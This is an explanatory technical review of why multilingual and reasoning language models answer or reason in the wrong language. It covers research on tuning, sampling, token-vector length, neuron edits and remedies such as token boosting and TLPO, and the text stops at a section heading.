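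Errors also lead to further errors. In training, the system predicts each word from the preceding words of a correct translation, but in use it relies on the words it has already generated. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) identifies this gap between training and testing as a major cause of off-target translation, in which the output is in the wrong language.

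### Tuning a multilingual model on English

Multilingual language models start with an advantage over these translation systems because their pretraining includes long stretches of ordinary text in every language they cover. Xue and colleagues (2020) introduced mT5, a model pretrained on 101 languages. They tuned it on English question answering, where the right answer is a phrase copied from a passage, and tested it on passages and questions in other languages.

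Sometimes the model found the right phrase but translated some or all of it into English. It answered "six years" where the Spanish passage had "seis años", and it began the Russian word for chloroplast in English before finishing it in Russian. Xue and colleagues call this accidental translation. In the two smallest models, it affected at least half of the answers that did not appear in the passage. Native speakers accepted some of the others as correct, such as a Russian noun with a different case ending.

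Xue and colleagues proposed much the same explanation, that the model never sees a non-English answer during tuning, so English gradually becomes the most likely language for any answer. To counter this, they mixed in one part of the original pretraining task, spread almost evenly over the 101 languages, for every 100 parts of question answering. In the two smallest models, answers that did not appear in the passage fell by more than 70%. The added text probably just kept Spanish words from becoming less likely. It can't have taught the model to answer questions in Spanish, because it contained no questions or answers.

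In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) studied a task with longer answers. They tuned mT5 to summarise English how-to guides and then gave it guides in other languages. The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, never summarised a Russian guide in Russian. The largest, with 13 billion, did so 57.5% of the time. At the first checkpoint, after 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, more than 60% of the characters the largest model wrote for Russian and Thai guides were already ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation.

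They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model itself alone and trains only a short series of artificial tokens placed before the input. The share of Russian summaries was higher, at 10.1% for the smallest model and 84.4% for the largest. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since the prompt-tuned models had received some additional pretraining in all the languages.)

Prompt tuning doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the artificial tokens would restore its old behaviour. The model therefore can't have literally lost an old skill by learning a new one, although Vu and colleagues describe the problem as this kind of loss, known as catastrophic forgetting. The tokens must have changed which language the model used. The researchers' results also show that the task and the language were closely linked. Going from one token to ten improved the largest model's Thai summaries by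 4.8 points on a word-overlap score but lowered the language detector's confidence that they were in Thai. With 100 tokens, both measures got worse.

Fully tuned models' answers suggest that they still understood the guides, though they might have lost some of their ability in other languages. Two of the researchers, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, each read 50 summaries per method. The fully tuned model often switched languages mid-sentence. In one summary it told the reader in English to go to a dentist, but wrote "dentist" in Hindi. The mixed summaries were still generally well formed, and a bilingual reader could follow them.

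As with question answering, adding 1% of unlabelled text in other languages made the model more likely to write in the right language, but the summaries didn't always improve. With prompt tuning, the French and Vietnamese summaries got worse even though more of them were in the right language.

Li and Murray (2023) argue in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* that tuning makes the model's internal representations of different languages too similar. This similarity helps when the model only has to sort texts into categories, since it can handle a Korean text like an English one, but to write Korean it still needs to keep the two languages apart.

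The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, also matters. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) found that choosing it carefully removes much of the wrong-language output. Xue and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task, so a lower rate with the same English examples might have caused less accidental translation.

### Chat models before and after tuning

Marchisio and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives monolingual line-level pass rates, in percent, for six languages (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese).

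| Model | Six languages, before tuning | Six languages, after tuning | All 15 languages, before | All 15 languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |

The fall from 98.5% to 6.0% is so large partly because Llama 2 did especially badly in these six languages, so the figures for all 15 languages are more representative. A model can also score high before tuning without giving useful answers. Command R's base model often translated a request instead of answering it, and a model that merely continues a Korean prompt in Korean passes the test.

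Tuning clearly doesn't have to cause language confusion, since the Command models improved. But Meta's and Cohere's models differ in many ways besides their tuning data. To isolate the effect of language, Marchisio and colleagues took Command R's base model and tuned it in several ways. They also tested it without further training, by putting worked examples in the prompt:

| Command R base model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
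|---|---|---|
| No changes | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Instruction tuning with 10% multilingual data | 98.3 | 78.2 |
| The same, then preference tuning with 50% multilingual data | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Question-and-answer format, no example | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| One worked example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Five worked examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |

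English-only instruction tuning lowered the monolingual pass rate by about eight points, while tuning with 10% of the data in other languages raised it to 98.3%. Most of this multilingual data was machine-translated, so a developer wouldn't need to commission thousands of new examples in every language. Repeated tests of the finished Command R model gave averages between 98.3% and 98.8%, so random sampling is unlikely to explain differences this large. Those tests don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

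The eight-point drop averages very different results for individual languages. After English-only tuning, Arabic fell from 94.9% to 54.1%, Korean from 94.2% to 66.7% and Turkish from 92.0% to 64.0%. Italian rose from 74.0% to 96.0%, Indonesian from 72.2% to 89.0% and Chinese from 68.1% to 82.0%. The tuning probably had two opposing effects. It made English more likely, but it also taught the model to answer requests instead of translating them. If so, the average understates how strongly English-only tuning can pull a model towards English. A language's script doesn't reliably predict which effect is stronger, since Turkish fell despite using the Latin alphabet and Chinese rose without using it.

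In the cross-lingual setting, multilingual data made almost no difference on average (78.2% compared with 78.3%). Marchisio and colleagues point out that the main skill here is following an English instruction, which English examples can teach. The effect again varied widely between languages. With the multilingual mix, Arabic rose from 70.0% to 89.1% and German fell from 77.7% to 62.4%.

The worked examples show that the base model could already write in a requested language. Its cross-lingual pass rate rose from 1.1% on the bare prompts to 90.7% with one example, with no change to its weights. The example was in a different language from the one requested, so it demonstrated how to follow the instruction without revealing the right language.

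The same technique made the finished Command R model worse. One worked example in another language reduced its monolingual pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3%, and its rate on English prompts fell from 99.5% to 5.5%. So a single example in the prompt can pull the model away from English too.

Preference tuning also led models to put more stray English words in answers in languages with non-Latin scripts. Among the answers in these languages that passed the line check, 96.2% had no stray English words after English instruction tuning, but only 90.9% had none after English preference tuning. The fall was smaller with multilingual data. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may reduce the probability of the words it trains on, even those in the preferred answers, which would make other words relatively more likely, but they did not test this.

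*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast between English-centric and multilingual tuning in smaller models. Llama 3 8B often switched to English, whereas a version with multilingual instruction tuning had a nearly perfect line-level pass rate. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had optimised for multilingual conversation, did equally well. The tuned Llama 3 is the more informative comparison because it started from the same model family and size.

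### What the training examples leave out

A model tuned only on good answers gets no signal that a correct answer in the wrong language is bad. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested whether this matters by tracking the loss on mixed-language answers while models trained on good ones. In both experiments, that loss fell steadily. A lower loss means a higher probability, so training on good answers also made the mixed-language ones more likely.

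The researchers then trained the models for three more passes through the data with ORPO, which rewards the preferred answer and penalises the rejected one. This reduced the confusion. Oh and colleagues also used pairs of right- and wrong-language answers to improve OLMo 3.1 modestly.

Models can also learn a mismatch between the prompt's language and the answer's directly from their training data. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compared several ways of tuning multilingual models, including SDRRL, a method for transferring knowledge from high-resource to low-resource languages. SDRRL's training data often pairs a request in one language with an answer in another. *CC-Tuning* found that models trained this way frequently switched away from the prompt's language, while the other methods caused little language confusion. The SDRRL models were reproducing a pattern in their training data rather than failing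 to generalise.

Training a model only on English examples can make it answer in another language. In unlearning, developers train a model to stop producing particular information. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) did this using only English examples, and Alibaba's Qwen2 then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2 did not show this confusion. One plausible reason is that unlearning made English answers less likely, and Qwen2, unlike Llama 2, had another strong language to switch to.

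### Why the task transfers when the language doesn't

There is good evidence that a model tuned on a task only in English can also do it in other languages. Xue and colleagues tuned mT5 on English examples of natural language inference, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without any examples in the other languages, the largest model averaged 85.0% accuracy. Adding machine-translated examples in each language raised this to only 87.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues (2022) found in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* that BLOOMZ and its mT5-based counterpart, mT0, could do tasks in languages that their tuning data had not included.

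These results are compatible with the wrong-language answers because the two tasks require different abilities. In the inference task, mT5 reads two sentences and writes a single token for the label, so it has to understand the language of the sentences but not choose a language to write in. Summarizing requires both, and the model can switch languages at each new word. A model could therefore score well on inference in Hindi and still write its Hindi summaries half in English.

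Marchisio and colleagues' experiment suggests an even narrower gap. After English-only instruction tuning, Command R's base model followed explicit requests for another language 78.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. It could evidently still write in other languages, and had learned to do so when an English instruction asked for it. But it became worse at answering Arabic or Korean prompts that didn't specify a language. English-only examples seem to teach a model to follow instructions about language, but not that it should normally answer in the user's language when there is no such instruction.

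Larger models do better in both respects. On TyDi QA, a multilingual reading-comprehension test, the largest version of mT5 scored 80.8 after English-only tuning and 88.5 after tuning on real examples in every language, a much smaller gap than the smallest version showed. Vu and colleagues also found that larger models kept to the user's language more often. But size alone doesn't prevent the problem. Llama 2 70B has more than five times as many parameters as the largest mT5 model, and its pass rate still collapsed after instruction tuning.

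## What happens at the word where the language changes?

Tuning can make a model more likely to use the wrong language. Because the model writes one token at a time, every switch starts at a particular token, which Marchisio and colleagues call the confusion point. In one of their examples, Cohere's Command R was explaining online safety to Korean schoolchildren when it put the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence, then continued in Korean. In another, Mistral's Mixtral was listing uses for cooking oil in Chinese when it switched mid-sentence to German, writing "verschiedenen Kochtechniken" ("various cooking techniques"). Its next sentence was in German too.

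When an answer switches from Korean to English, either the model ranked a Korean word first and the random draw picked an English one, or the model ranked the English word first. In the second case, making the draw less random wouldn't prevent the switch.

### Unlucky draws

Many chat systems set a temperature (T) and also use nucleus sampling, which rules out the least likely tokens. The system adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a set share p. It then scales the probabilities of these tokens (the nucleus) up to total 100% and draws only from them.

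Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown" and five candidates for the next token, one of them the Chinese word for "fox". With p set to 0.75, the numbers in percent are:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Chance of a draw at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Chance of a draw at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 55.9 | 66.0 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
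| dog | 0.20 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 24.1 |
| cube | −0.10 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "fox" in Chinese | −0.20 | 8.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| after | −0.30 | 6.9 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |

At T = 0.5, "fox" and "dog" together reach 74.5%, so the system adds "cube" and stops. The Chinese word has a probability of 8.4% but no chance of appearing. At T = 1 the probabilities are closer together and the first three tokens reach only 73.1%. The Chinese word now gets into the nucleus, and the system draws it 16.2% of the time. (The paper's caption has the effect of temperature the wrong way round.)

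If real errors happen this way, confusion points should be positions where several tokens had similar probabilities. Entropy measures this:

H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Marchisio and colleagues had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts with 100 tokens each, at a temperature of 0.7, and measured the entropy at all 1,500 positions. Five answers contained stray English, and they switched into it at nine points, called confusion points. Mean entropy was 1.228 at those nine points and 0.356 everywhere else. The nucleus, the set of likely tokens the model samples from, held 3.56 tokens on average at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one case, the English word "called" was the third most likely token and had a 22.1% chance.

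Nine confusion points from one model in one language is very little data. Some of the difference is also inevitable, because sampling can pick a second- or third-choice token only where the nucleus has more than one token. The result does suggest that the problem is local, since away from the confusion points the five faulty answers had about the same entropy as the other ten (0.337 and 0.365).

Changing the temperature is a better test. At a temperature of 0, where the system always takes the most likely token, 97.2% of Command R's answers that passed the line check had no stray English. The share was 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1. For Japanese, it fell from 96.9% to 74.5%, and for Chinese, from 95.9% to 74.7%. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives lower figures for a temperature of 1.) Shrinking the nucleus had much less effect. With the temperature at 0.3, lowering p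 from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the share from 96.3% to 97.4%.

So random draws caused many of Command R's stray words, but not all, because 2.8% of its answers still had one at a temperature of 0. Random draws caused few whole-line errors, since the monolingual line-level pass rate fell only from 98.8% at a temperature of 0 to 96.8% at 1.

Beam search keeps several unfinished answers at once, extends each, and retains those with the highest total probability, with no random draw. When Marchisio and colleagues went from one unfinished answer to ten, the share of monolingual answers without stray English rose from 97.8% to 99.0%. But the cross-lingual line-level pass rate fell from 74.1% to 68.4%, and from 73.9% to 65.6% for languages outside the Indo-European family. The cross-lingual prompts were in English, so an English answer may have been the most probable overall, and a more thorough search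 would find it more often.

Marchisio and colleagues suggest that beam search may still be better than nucleus sampling, because sampling never scored above 68.2% on the cross-lingual prompts. This comparison looks unreliable. Beam search that keeps only one unfinished answer is the same procedure as sampling at a temperature of 0, so the two should have scored the same. Beam search scored 74.1% with that setting, so something else probably differed between the runs.

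### When the wrong language ranks first

Zhang and colleagues looked at confusion points, where the output switches to the wrong language, in Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, as it translated the sentences in FLORES-NO-LATIN. The wrong-language token was already the most likely one at 56.74% of these points, so always taking the most likely token would still produce the error in most cases. When they decoded this way, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

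They also found a token in the right language among the top three candidates at 99.29% of confusion points. When the model should have continued in Hebrew, for example, a Hebrew token was nearly always in second or third place, behind a token in another language. We would expect Hebrew tokens to be much further down the list if the model couldn't continue in Hebrew. Giving too much probability to the wrong language is a much smaller fault than not knowing Hebrew, and it can be corrected without teaching the model anything new.

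This evidence has some limits. A token in the right language can still be the wrong word. Qwen3-8B's translation score stayed at 12.1 when Zhang and colleagues blocked the wrong-language tokens, which suggests that the replacements were acceptable, but a score based on word overlap could easily miss a few bad words. Zhang and colleagues also define confusion points more loosely than Marchisio and colleagues, counting any position where a token in a new language is among the candidates for the draw. The sample may also have been small, since 80 out of 141 and 140 out of 141 would give exactly these two percentages.

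Command R's stray words depended heavily on temperature, while Qwen3-8B's apparently didn't. The two studies don't really conflict, because the same visible error can have different causes in different models. A developer could test whether a model's errors depend on temperature by running it at a temperature of 0 and counting the errors that remain.

### Longer vectors for common languages

Why would a model rank a Chinese or English token first in the middle of a Hebrew sentence? Zhang and colleagues trace part of the answer to the last step of the calculation. By that point the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. It also stores a list of the same length, eᵢ, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit of token i is the dot product of the two, which has three factors:

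logitᵢ = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos θᵢ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, ‖eᵢ‖ is the length of the token's vector, and θᵢ is the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. Since ‖h‖ is the same for every candidate, it can't change their order. But ‖eᵢ‖ can change the order, even though it doesn't depend on the context.

Suppose the hidden state has length 10. A Hebrew token has a vector of length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50 with the hidden state, and an English token has a vector of length 1.3 and a cosine of 0.40. The Hebrew vector is more closely aligned with the hidden state, but its logit is 5.0 and the English token's is 5.2. With no other candidates and a temperature of 1, the model would write English 55% of the time. Dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector gives 5.0 for Hebrew and 4.0 for English, which lowers English's share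 to 27%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real vocabularies are lopsided in this way. They took the longest 5% of token vectors in five models and calculated what share of each script group's tokens fell in that set. If vector length were unrelated to language, every share would be close to 5%.

| Model | Latin alphabet (%) | Chinese and Japanese (%) | Other scripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
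| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 10.7 | 0.1 |

Every model does badly on scripts other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese. Zhang and colleagues label this group "low-resource", but it includes Korean, Arabic and Russian, which have plenty of text on the web. The imbalance therefore comes from how much of each script was in a model's training data, or how its tokenizer divides words, rather than from a general shortage of text.

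At one confusion point in Qwen3-8B, dividing the logits by vector length removed the leading wrong-language tokens from the top ten. This is a single example, and the researchers say vector length explains only some of the errors. It can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long vectors, or between two languages whose tokens both have short ones. It also fits GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, poorly. None of that model's Chinese or Japanese tokens have vectors in the longest 5%, yet 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters.

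### The last layers of Llama 3

Vector length affects only the final conversion into logits. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, by Ercong Nie, Helmut Schmid and Hinrich Schütze, examines the layers just before that conversion. It compares Llama 3 8B, which often switches to English, with a multilingually tuned version of the same model.

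First they tested how much depends on the confusion point itself. Whenever Llama 3 switched languages, they replaced the first wrong token with the one the multilingual version produced for the same prompt, then let Llama 3 continue. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. In Italian it rose from 34% to 86%, but in Korean only from 23% to 45%. Many answers evidently go wrong because of one token, after which the model stays in that token's language. The multilingual version still scored much higher, at 96.8%, so other answers must switch again later.

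They then used a version of the logit lens called TunedLens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer, to list the ten highest-ranked tokens at every layer. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated whether or not the answer would go wrong. In correct answers, tokens in the wanted language overtook the English ones in the last few layers. Before a confusion point they didn't. Nie and colleagues conclude that language confusion is a failure of the language transition, the stage at which a shared internal representation becomes words of the output language. (Some factual errors seem to arise at the same stage.)

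Part of this finding is true by definition, because the last layer determines the output, so an English output means English ranked high there. The informative part is how similar good and bad answers look before that layer. The measurements are also rough, because the researchers used fastText to identify the language of single tokens, and Marchisio and colleagues considered it unreliable on text of fewer than five words.

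The case for the last layers is stronger because Nie and colleagues also intervened on them. Each layer of Llama 3 8B contains 14,336 units called neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by a number (its activation) that depends on the text. A neuron's importance for a token w is how much adding it raises the token's log probability:

importance = log p(w | with the neuron) − log p(w | without it)

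The neurons that contributed most to the wrong token were concentrated in the final layers. Nie and colleagues then set the activations of 100 neurons to zero, choosing them in three different ways:

| Which 100 neurons they switched off | Lines in the right language (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.73 |
| Those most often important at confusion points | 35.75 |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.08 |
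| Those whose importance fell most after multilingual tuning | 77.75 |

Switching off the neurons chosen by the first method did nothing, so it is not enough to switch off arbitrary busy neurons in the last layers. With the best method, Chinese rose from 24% to 89% and Italian from 40% to 95%. These neurons clearly help cause the switch to English, at least in this model. The set also worked on prompts from a different source than those used to choose it.

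Editing neurons is less convincing as a practical remedy. The model tuned on multiple languages put 98% of its lines in the right language, and the edited model came within ten points of it in only four of 14 languages. In Korean the gap was 60 points. The paper still describes the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages. The best method of choosing neurons also requires a multilingual version of the same model, and a developer who has one could use it instead.

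There were side effects as well. Average accuracy on natural language inference fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%, but some languages changed more. Turkish rose from 46% to 52%, Vietnamese fell from 46% to 37%, and Russian fell from 37% to 30%, which is worse than guessing among the three labels. Accuracy on judging whether product reviews were positive or negative barely changed.

### Three ways to intervene

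If the model already has a good continuation in the right language and merely ranks it too low, a developer can try to change the ranking directly. Zhang and colleagues built the Language Confusion Gate, a small add-on that blocks tokens from unwanted scripts. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, raise the logits of every token in the wanted language. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, retrain the model itself, but only at confusion points (the name stands for Token-Level Policy Optimization). The table gives one typical gain and one typical cost for each:

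| Remedy | What it changes | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Confusion Gate | Which tokens the system may draw | Qwen3-8B translations with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0% | Where Latin letters can be appropriate, the share of translations using them fell from 46.3% to 25.9% |
| Token boosting | The logits | Llama 3 8B summaries of Korean articles in the wrong language fell from 27.3% to 10.4% | Qwen3-4B's score for Hindi summaries fell from 21.8 to 16.6 |
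| TLPO | The model's weights | Answers free of unwanted languages rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, not counting English as unwanted | Average accuracy fell from 58.4% to 58.1% |

These figures can't show which remedy is best. The models, languages and definitions of an error all differ, and the people who invented each remedy also tested it.

The gate is a small neural network that takes the model's final hidden state and predicts which of four script groups the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the model's own top candidates, after dividing the logits by vector length so that long vectors had no advantage. For Qwen3-8B, a gate trained without this correction left stray Latin letters in 6.2% of translations, compared with 2.0% for a gate trained with it. For Gemma 3, which has a milder imbalance in vector length,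 the figures were 0.6% and 0.5%. This difference between the models supports the vector-length account better than the single confusion point described above.

To avoid interfering too often, the gate always allows the script of the previous word, and it does nothing if the model's leading candidates include no token from a permitted script. It still blocks some legitimate words. In translations where human annotators judged Qwen3-8B's use of English natural, the gate would have allowed the English 86.7% of the time. It also never blocks the "everything else" group, so it would not have stopped OLMo 3.1 from starting a word in Russian letters in its Korean answer. Nor would it stop an English word in a Spanish sentence.

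Token boosting is simpler. It adds a constant α to the logit of every token written in the wanted script, as well as to numbers, punctuation and the marker that ends the answer. For any two boosted tokens m and n with logits vₘ and vₙ, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same:

e^(vₘ + α) / e^(vₙ + α) = e^vₘ / e^vₙ

The boost multiplies the odds of boosted tokens relative to unboosted ones by e^α. Ukarapol and colleagues set α to 5, which gives a factor of about 148. In the invented example of a Korean summary that starts in English 91% of the time after tuning, this boost would lower that figure to about 6%.

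Most of the improvement in their experiment came from the prompt. When Korean instructions didn't name a language, 99.6% of Llama 3 8B's summaries were in the wrong language. Asking for Korean by name reduced this to 27.3%, and boosting then reduced it to 10.4%, slightly better than a version of the model with multilingual tuning (12.4%). The result for the ordinary Japanese prompt looks wrong, because 98.3% of the summaries were reportedly not in Japanese, yet they overlapped with the Japanese reference summaries almost as much as those from the prompt that asked for Japanese.

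In Ukarapol and colleagues' Hindi results, boosting lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about a quarter, even though the model had made no wrong-language errors to fix. They nevertheless report no loss on Qwen3-4B and argue that boosting can't harm quality because it preserves the ranking within a language. They overlook tokens outside the boosted set that a good answer needs, such as foreign names. It may also matter that some tokens contain only part of a character, which makes them hard to assign to a script.

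An adaptive version is meant to protect foreign words. It compares the most probable token in the wanted language with the most probable one outside it, and boosts the wanted language only if their probabilities are less than 0.8 apart. This let the model keep English terms that the plain version, with the boost set too high, had spelled out in Thai letters. But the adaptive version also applies no boost when the model gives a token in the wrong language a much higher probability, and it generated text about 27% more slowly. Both versions require the wanted language to be specified in advance, which the gate does not, and both work poorly for languages that use the Latin alphabet.

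TLPO makes a lasting change to the model, so it adds nothing to the work of generating an answer. During training, the model answers a prompt, and a program finds the first token in an unwanted language. It then takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position, lets the model write three more tokens after each of them, and checks which ones lead to the wrong language. Each candidate tᵢ receives a training signal

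Aᵢ = π(tᵢ) · (R(tᵢ) − μ) / Z

where π(tᵢ) is its current probability, R(tᵢ) its reward, μ the average reward weighted by probability, and Z a constant that makes the sizes of all the signals add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are an English token with a probability of 0.5 and two Korean ones with 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward is 1 for Korean and 0 for English. The average reward is 0.5 and the signals come out at −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. Training pushes English down and Korean up, and it favours the two Korean tokens in the same proportion as before.

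Choo and colleagues tested this on four small models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They found that training also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens that were not among the candidates. This would make sense if the models have components that promote a whole language at once, as the neuron experiments on Llama 3 also suggest.

Methods that train on whole answers had worse side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers reached a pass rate of 99.1%, almost the same as TLPO's, but average accuracy dropped from 58.4% to 50.7%. ORPO reached a pass rate of 97.3% with an accuracy of 55.1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that ORPO reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%. Choo and colleagues also tried rewarding every answer free of language confusion. They abandoned the attempt when the answers kept getting shorter, presumably because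 a short answer has fewer chances to go wrong.

TLPO's 99.2% excludes the most common kind of language confusion, unwanted English. Choo and colleagues didn't count English as an error in that test because English abbreviations and technical terms are normal in many languages. When they did count it, TLPO raised the pass rate from the original models' 63.3% to 77.6%, but accuracy fell by about two points, and it fell further with the other training methods. They attribute the loss to suppressing English, which these models rely on for much of their knowledge and reasoning.

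## Why do reasoning models mix languages, and is it an error?

The accuracy losses Choo and colleagues reported may mean that models reason better when they can use English. This is easier to study in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and sometimes switch languages partway through. While solving a geometry problem in Chinese, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" to describe a division by zero, then continued in Chinese and reached the correct answer. Such mixing is an error only if it makes the answer worse or causes trouble for someone who has to read the reasoning.

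### A reward that ignores language

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution. Training then makes the whole text more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, this way, starting directly from a pretrained model. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, such as putting the reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. Guo and colleagues think this may be because its pretraining text was mostly in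 those two languages.

Such a reward can encourage mixing without ever measuring it. For each question, R1-Zero made 16 attempts, and attempt i received the training signal

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose eight attempts mix languages and six of those are right, while only two of the eight unmixed attempts are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt gets +1 and each wrong one −1. The mixed attempts get +4 in total and the unmixed ones −4, so training makes mixing more common. If four attempts of each kind were right, the signals would cancel out.

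The attempts that mixed languages might have succeeded because they were more thorough, not because of the mixing. Training would then reinforce the mixing along with the thoroughness. Whether or not mixing helped, the model would mix languages because of what training rewarded, not because it failed to carry an ability over to a new language.

### What DeepSeek's language reward cost

For R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language:

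language reward = words of the reasoning in the target language / all words of the reasoning

They added this language reward to the other rewards. Chinese reasoning of 1,000 words, 50 of them English, would score 0.95, so replacing the English words would add only 0.05. If a right answer is worth 1, the model would get a higher total reward on average by keeping those words if they raised its chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. The language reward has more influence on easy questions. When all 16 attempts are right, their rewards may differ only in the language score, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized training signals.

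Guo and colleagues describe the reduction in performance from the language reward as slight. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without the reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, whereas the model trained with it kept to one language. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

This result is weak evidence that mixing helps reasoning, though other researchers often cite it as a sign of that. It comes from one small model and appears on only one of two tests. Adding a second training goal can also reduce performance on the first, even if mixing is useless. The finished R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% versus 77.9%) and lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% versus 88.1%), but the two models' training differed in too many ways to attribute either difference to the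 language reward.

### Which stage of training brings the mixing

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from successive stages of training on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They left formulas out of the count because these look the same in both languages. The table gives results for problems in Chinese:

| Model | Latest type of training | Solutions that mix languages (%) | Average tokens between switches |
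|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.8 | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4 | 217 |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2 | 586 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction and preference tuning | 8.4 | 3,575 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9 | 7,049 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards and language reward | 27.1 | 688 |

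When the problems were in English, none of these models mixed languages in more than 0.6% of its solutions. Almost all of the mixing was therefore English appearing in Chinese reasoning.

Li and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards leads to language mixing. The first three Alibaba models fit this conclusion well. QwQ-32B-Preview had more chances to switch languages than the instruction-tuned model because its solutions were longer, but its switches were also much closer together. The DeepSeek models fit poorly, since R1-Zero, which had no language reward, mixed languages in hardly more solutions than DeepSeek-V3, and R1 mixed more than R1-Zero even though it was trained not to. Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero mixed so little because they had it always choose the most likely token. They call their conclusion preliminary because the models differ in more than one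 stage of training.

They also followed a small model through training with verifiable rewards and tested it on problems in English. The share of its solutions that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. Five checkpoints had both mixed and unmixed solutions. At four of them, the mixed solutions scored higher on average, for example 0.524 compared with 0.386 after 400 steps. At the other, the unmixed solutions scored higher (0.611 compared with 0.555), but there may have been only nine of them, since the published shares would fit 64 solutions per checkpoint. The overall pattern matches the invented example of 16 attempts and has the same weakness, because the mixed solutions may have scored higher for some reason other than the mixing.

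Some switches don't look like attempts to reason better. Switching to English for "undefined" saves a token, since the word takes one token in English and two in Chinese. Other switches are for technical terms, like "Pythagorean identity", or stock phrases, like "wait" and "Final Answer", which the model may have picked up from training examples. QwQ-32B-Preview also sometimes switched entirely to English when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

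### Forcing the model to use one language

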